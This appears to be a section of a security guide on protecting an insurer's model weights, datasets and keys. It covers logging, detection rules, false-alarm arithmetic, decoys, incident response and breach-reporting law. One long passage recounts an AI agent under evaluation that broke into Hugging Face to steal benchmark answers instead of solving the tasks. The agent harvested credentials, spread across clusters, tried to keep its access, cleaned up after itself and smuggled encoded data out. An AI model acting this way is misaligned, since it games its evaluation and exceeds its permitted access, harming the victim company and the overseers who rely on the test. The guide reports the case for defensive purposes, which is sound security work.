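The insurer's most valuable artifacts are small, and many employees use them. The most likely thieves are criminals who want keys to resell or letters to use for extortion. RAND's scale covers only the weights of leading models, so the insurer could reach a high level on it and still leave its letters readable by everyone in the office. Its twelve data scientists already fit within all three of RAND's limits on access, but that doesn't make its models any safer. RAND's third level also calls for two dozen security staff, twice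 the number of data scientists.

RAND advises small and medium-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted security platforms. At the first two levels, it expects a home-made login system to create more weaknesses than it fixes. The insurer should therefore use its cloud provider's tools for logins, encryption and temporary credentials, and spend its own time deciding who needs access to what.

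### Recounting what the notebook opens

Suppose the insurer adopts three of the measures. It deletes the old research folder, with its checkpoints and scripts, and cancels the shared login and repository token exposed there. It replaces permanent MLflow passwords with logins that expire after eight hours. Finally, it requires separate approval to download weights, both through MLflow and from the storage behind it.

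The intruder is on the office network, as before, and finds the notebook with the MLflow login. The table counts inventory lines and data after each change.

| Measures in place | Intruder opens the notebook within eight hours | Intruder opens it a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 lines, 15.03 TB | 7 lines, 15.03 TB |
| Research folder deleted, its logins cancelled | 3 lines, 78 GB | 3 lines, 78 GB |
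| Expiring MLflow logins added | 3 lines, 78 GB | Nothing |
| Approval for downloading weights added | 1 line, 30 GB | Nothing |

Deletion puts more than 99% of the data out of the intruder's reach. Expiring logins help most with old notebooks, which are probably the most common kind in a shared folder. With all three measures in place, a quick intruder can still read the training-run records and learn which models exist and which performed best.

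These numbers hold only if MLflow enforces its permissions correctly and nobody has pasted another key into the run records. They also apply only to the notebook. An intruder who takes over a data scientist's laptop while its owner is logged in can use whatever that person has open, including any downloads approved that day.

The three measures also leave the vector database open to the whole office. To fix that, the insurer has to restrict it to the claims assistant and the data engineers who maintain it.

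## Detecting a search for artifacts and responding to a breach

Even with the old research folder gone and the vector database restricted, an intruder on a data scientist's laptop can still reach some of the insurer's artifacts. The insurer then needs to notice the intruder quickly and know how to respond.

### Why a search looks like ordinary work

An intruder with a data scientist's login makes the same requests as a data scientist starting a new project, who opens the model registry, reads about a few models and downloads one to try it. Someone who only reads leaves no trace except log entries, which exist only if logging was already on.

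The defender can therefore learn very little from one request and has to look at combinations, such as an account that reads about every model in an afternoon or one that downloads from a new place.

Programs are easier to watch than people because they do the same few things every day. If the account used by the insurer's estimate service requests the list of models even once, that justifies an alert. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human".

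### Which logs to switch on first

Detection rules only work on recorded events, and the most important events are often not recorded. Amazon's audit service, CloudTrail, records requests to list or describe models, but it records file downloads only if the customer turns that on and pays for it. With the default settings, the insurer could see that an intruder had listed the models but not whether the intruder had downloaded one.

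| Log | What it can show | A common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry and experiment tracker | Who listed, searched or opened entries | Shared logins hide which person it was |
| File storage | Who downloaded or replaced each file | Downloads not recorded by default |
| Container registry | Who fetched which image | Servers fetch images all day |
| Code repository | Who copied a whole project | Short retention |
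| Vector database | Who searched or exported the text | Often no log at all |
| Login records | New devices, places and failed attempts | Programs' accounts left out |
| Outgoing traffic | How much data left, and where it went | Downloads made directly from the cloud provider |

Hawkins advises starting the MLflow server with extra logging options and sending the logs to a central system that can compare them with others. These options are for the Gunicorn web server, so a company whose version of MLflow runs on something else needs different ones. The simplest way to check the logging is for a colleague to download a harmless model and see whether the log shows the account, the address and the file.

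The insurer should keep its logs for at least several months, where its everyday accounts can't delete them. Fireworks AI did not report that weights had leaked until a month after it discovered the breach. By then, a company that kept its logs for only two weeks could not have checked them.

### IBM's detection rules

Hawkins wrote a rule for Amazon SageMaker that looks for one account, at one internet address, that does four things within 24 hours: lists the models, asks for the details of one, downloads a file from storage, and checks whether the storage keeps old versions of its files. The first three actions together suggest someone who didn't know what the company had and was looking for something to take.

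A second rule looks for the same events plus an upload, which suggests that somebody has replaced a model. A third looks for changes to a notebook machine's start-up settings, followed by a restart. For Azure Machine Learning, Hawkins compares the platform's records of who looked up models with the storage system's records of downloads and uploads.

The method for MLflow is simpler. It searches the server's log for requests that list model versions and requests that fetch files. Another search looks for the name of the IBM testers' tool, so it misses an intruder who renames it or uses different software.

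Hawkins shows that the SageMaker rules caught the team's simulated attacks, but gives no false-alarm rates. The rules may also fit those attacks too closely. An intruder who uses other software may never ask about old versions, so the insurer should test the theft rule with and without the condition that the intruder does so.

### Counting the false alarms

Suppose a larger company has 200 people who work with models, and each of them triggers the theft rule on 10% of working days. That gives

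200 × 0.10 = 20 alerts a day, or 100 in a five-day week.

If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the company needs 25 hours of work a week to find out, almost every time, that a data scientist was doing their job. The people who check the alerts will soon stop reading them carefully. Now suppose that only 2% of the alerts come from a source that the account has not used before. If the company adds that condition, it gets

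100 × 0.02 = 2 alerts a week,

which takes half an hour. If one real intruder a year triggers both rules, the broad rule buries that alert among about 5,200 others and the narrow rule among about 104.

The insurer has only 12 data scientists. At the same rates, the broad rule would produce six alerts a week, which one person could check in an hour and a half. The narrow rule would produce about one every eight weeks. A small company can therefore use a rule that would produce too many alerts for a large one to check. These rates are invented, but any company can measure its own by running the rule over last month's logs before it switches on the alerts.

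The narrow rule misses intruders who work from a familiar source. Hawkins and colleagues reached one client's models from a data scientist's own workstation, which would not count as a new source. The intruder who finds the notebook on the insurer's office network might also go unnoticed, because many offices share one internet address. Both rules miss someone who lists the models on Monday and downloads one on Wednesday, or who reads a model's location in a settings file and downloads it without listing anything.

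So the company should keep the broad rule running without alerts, as a record to consult when something else looks wrong. It can also add other narrow conditions, such as a data scientist downloading models from a project they have never worked on, or one account downloading more in an hour than it normally does in a month.

Elastic, a security-software company, recommends looking for the results of an intrusion as well as for particular tools. Its examples include a program that starts collecting passwords, a credential used from a new location, and a data-processing service that contacts an unusual address. Elastic sells rules for detecting all of these, but its reasoning is sound because an intruder can change tools more easily than avoid using stolen credentials.

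### Decoy models, datasets and keys

A decoy is a file, account or key that nobody needs for their work, so almost any use of it is suspicious. The insurer could register a fake model called "fraud-detector-prod", store a few hundred invented claim letters, and leave a fake cloud key in an old notebook.

The key is probably the most useful of the three, because thieves test keys quickly. In one of the 2026 thefts, somebody tried a stolen model-service key within half an hour. If that key had been a decoy, its owner would have learned of the break-in then. A decoy key must not grant access to anything, and the service that receives it must report the attempt.

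A decoy dataset can reveal a theft that the logs did not record. For example, if a dataset of customer letters includes an invented customer whose email address appears nowhere else, any message to that address shows that someone has copied the letters. A decoy model should trigger an alert only when someone downloads it, because everyone who opens the registry sees its name.

Suppose a registry has 12 real models and two decoys, and an intruder downloads three at random. The chance that at least one is a decoy is

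1 − (12/14 × 11/13 × 10/12) = 0.40, or 40%.

Real intruders don't choose at random. An attractive name makes an intruder more likely to take a decoy, but one who takes only the model labelled "champion" will never touch a decoy.

The best measurement of decoys comes from an experiment on ordinary networks that Ferguson-Walter and colleagues published in 2021. More than 130 professional penetration testers attacked test networks, some of which had decoy computers, and the researchers told some of the testers that there might be deception. The testers' behaviour changed most when decoys were present and they had been warned. This suggests that a company loses little if intruders learn that it uses decoys, as long as they don't know which computers are decoys. The study doesn't show how often a false model or dataset would catch an intruder, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for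 those.

Decoys can also cause accidents. An engineer might train the claims assistant on the invented letters, or the insurer's own password scanner might test the false key and set off the alarm. The insurer should keep a short, restricted list of its decoys. The false model should have no approved hash, so production servers will not load it.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The best public account of a search for machine-learning artifacts comes from Hugging Face. On 16 July 2026, the company disclosed that an intruder had reached internal datasets and service credentials. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that the intruder was an AI agent it was evaluating for its ability to attack software. Hugging Face published a much longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

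According to the report's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agent inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to ExploitGym, the benchmark it was taking. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal those answers instead of solving the problems.

The agent got in through the service that processes datasets uploaded by users. A malicious dataset made the service reveal passwords and then run the agent's code. The agent then collected more credentials. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, one internal service used the same powerful credential for several clusters (groups of servers), so stealing it gave the agent control of them almost at once. The agent also used a password from the processing service's settings to read an internal database,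 and it gained write access to a small number of code repositories.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day.

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Getting in and setting up communication |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring quietly |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading to more servers and the internal network |
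| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials, reaching source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

These add up to 17,613 actions, the total on a replay page that Hugging Face published with its report, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. On the Saturday, the agent averaged more than five actions a minute. The true total may be higher, because the count covers only actions that investigators could recover. They obtained some of the agent's own logs from an outside server it had used as a base, whereas most victims would have only their own logs.

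Most of the actions failed. The agent tried twice to enter the main production database, but it accepted connections only from approved addresses. The agent also proposed a change to the company's source code, apparently to make an automated build system reveal more credentials, but controls on what that system could run stopped the attempt. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the report, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the agent only ever asked the cloud provider to simulate destructive commands.

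Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced weak signals, and a language model that sorts alerts connected them and identified an attack. noze reports that the signals were never connected while the attack was running, but Hugging Face's own disclosure says that connecting them revealed it. The system wrongly rated the resulting alert as less than critical, so nobody paged the on-call team immediately, and much of the activity took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

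A decoy dataset with a suitable name in an internal store might have helped. The agent was searching for anything connected with its benchmark, so the decoy would have been an obvious target.

Once the security team understood what was happening, it shut down the dataset service and cut off the agent's access to the internal network. It closed both flaws that had let the agent in and rebuilt the affected clusters. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) lists the credentials the company replaced, including database passwords, cloud keys, network keys and the keys that sign login tokens. The company did this even for clusters that the agent had not entered directly. Each cluster now has its own credential, and programs that process datasets can no longer obtain the cloud credentials of the machine they run on.

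### What Hugging Face found untouched

The agent accessed customer content only in five datasets connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. It also read some records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no changes to its users' models, datasets or apps. Its container images and published software matched their expected hashes, and a review of the code repositories found no unauthorised changes.

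A matching hash is good evidence that nobody changed a file, but it is much harder to prove that nothing left the network. Hugging Face's network records showed no sign of bulk copying from the internal database, but Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that data could still have left. The agent broke its data into small encoded pieces and sent some of them through ordinary public websites and Hugging Face's own platform. At the insurer, a check for bulk copying could easily miss the 168 MB adapter.

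The accounts also disagree on some details. OpenAI's first statement says that its models took the solutions from Hugging Face's production database, whereas the later report describes failed attempts on the main database and successful access to another. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the agent used a stolen key to register its own devices on the company's private network 181 times, while noze reports that it reached 181 devices there. The MIT Sloan version fits better with the agent's pattern of setting itself up again under new names. An investigator would have to delete 181 false entries if that version is correct, but inspect 181 company machines if noze's is.

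The report comes from the victim, with contributions from OpenAI, and noze notes that it is not an independent investigation. But it includes times, counts and the company's own mistakes, which is far more than most victims publish. It shows that an intruder can search for a specific dataset very quickly. It is weaker evidence of how criminals behave, because a criminal would probably have taken more than benchmark answers.

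### The order of response

Suppose the insurer sees that a data scientist's account, used from an unknown address, has listed every model and downloaded the adapter. It should contain the intrusion, preserve the evidence, list the artifacts involved, replace keys, verify the models and data, decide whether to treat any model as disclosed, and notify those affected. Each step depends partly on the one before.

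The insurer should contain the breach first, because the damage grows while the intruder is active. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent at Hugging Face went from a single container to control of several clusters in under 13 hours. The insurer should disable the account and end its open sessions, since changing a password may leave an existing session running. It should also disconnect the laptop from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold evidence. The Hugging Face agent found another route whenever defenders closed one, so the insurer should use its map to close all the likely routes at the same time.

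It should also stop its servers from loading new models, in case the intruder has moved the "champion" label.

Next, someone has to save the logs and copy the affected disks, because rebuilding a machine destroys the evidence on it. Cloud machines that delete themselves when a job ends can destroy evidence even sooner. Analysis tools may also fail when a company needs them. Hugging Face tried to study the attack with commercial language models, including Anthropic's, but they refused much of the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. The insurer probably can't run such a large model itself, but it can test its tools on an old attack log and arrange outside help in advance.

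The insurer can then list the artifacts in three groups: those the intruder could have reached, those they opened, and those that left the network. The map shows the first group, access logs show the second, and traffic records help identify the third. If a log is missing, the insurer should keep the artifacts that log covered in the first group and mark them as unresolved rather than safe.

The insurer should immediately cancel any key that the intruder is already using, but replace the others after containment, because an intruder who still controls a machine can read new keys as soon as they arrive. At Hugging Face, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets because the agent had encoded the rest. The insurer should therefore use the map as well as the logs to identify every key that a compromised machine could read, and replace them all, starting with those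 that give the most access. Keys that sign login tokens need special attention because someone who holds one can make new tokens after the insurer cancels the old ones.

The insurer also needs to replace the keys before it compares its models and data with their approved hashes. Otherwise, an intruder with a working key could alter a file just after the insurer checks it.

Notifying people comes last in this order, but preparation should start on the first day because legal deadlines may already be running. An early notice should separate what the company knows from what it is still checking. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that it had not finished assessing the effect on customers and partners, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Wrongly reassuring them would have been worse than giving an incomplete notice. The company was also ready to respond to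 evidence from others. When OpenAI asked it on 20 July to cancel some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation, Hugging Face had already done so.

### When to treat a model as disclosed

The insurer must decide, often without proof, whether to assume that an outsider has the weights. The decision depends on what the logs recorded.

| What the evidence shows | How to treat the model |
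|---|---|
| The intruder opened only the list of models | Name and purpose known, weights not disclosed |
| A download started and stopped early | Disclosed if the part taken is useful alone |
| A download finished | Disclosed |
| The account could read the file, and downloads were not logged | Disclosed, unless traffic records rule it out |
| The intruder controlled a server running the model | Disclosed, because the weights were in its memory |

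Traffic records can sometimes settle the matter. Suppose they show that no more than 100 MB left the insurer's systems during the intrusion. The repair-cost model takes up 1.2 GB, so the intruder can't have taken the whole file as it was. An intruder with control of a machine could have compressed it first, though. At 4 bits per parameter, the model comes to

300 million × 0.5 bytes = 150 MB.

That is still more than 100 MB, so the insurer can be fairly confident that the complete model wasn't stolen. If the total had been 400 MB, the insurer could not have ruled out a compressed copy. The calculation works only if the records cover every route out, including direct downloads from the cloud provider.

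If the insurer treats the repair-cost model as disclosed, it can run the full-access tests described earlier, use the results to decide whether to retrain, and send more of the high estimates to a human inspector. A disclosed adapter may reproduce parts of customers' letters. The insurer should test for this, and its lawyers should treat any personal details the tests reveal as leaked data.

For the insurer, treating a stolen model as safe is a worse mistake than treating a safe model as disclosed, because a fraudster can then work undisturbed for months. After a false alarm, the insurer only has to pay for some tests and inspections that it could probably use anyway.

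### When the law requires a report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not always require a developer to report the theft of a leading model's weights. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts directly only if it results in death or bodily injury. Theft could also count indirectly if it led to a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments in 2026 brought its definition close to California's. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was broader and covered stolen weights if the theft provided evidence of an increased risk of serious harm.

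In the European Union's AI Act, the term "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Theft of weights doesn't clearly qualify unless it leads to one of these. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for the first report. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the act.

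| Rule | Who must report | When stolen weights count | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | If death, injury or a catastrophe results | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ operations | If a serious incident results | Without undue delay |
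| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | As a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for the first report |

Under the American laws, the authorities may hear about a theft of model weights only after somebody has been hurt, when it is too late to watch for misuse of the model. This is why Anthropic proposed in June that theft of weights should itself count as a critical safety incident. A developer can report a theft earlier, and has good reason to if it suspects a foreign government.

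None of these rules applies to the insurer's own repair-cost model. One training run uses eight processors for 72 hours. If each does 400 trillion operations a second, the run takes

8 × 72 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 8.3 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is less than a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold.

The insurer's duties to report a breach come from the personal data around its models. If the letters or photographs concern people in the EU, the insurer normally has 72 hours under the General Data Protection Regulation from becoming aware of a breach to tell the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. American states have their own breach laws. New York's financial regulator requires the insurers it licenses to report certain incidents, including incidents at a supplier, within 72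 hours of determining that they happened. The insurer's contract with the labelling firm should therefore require the firm to report any breach within a day, and should name the person at the insurer who will receive the report.
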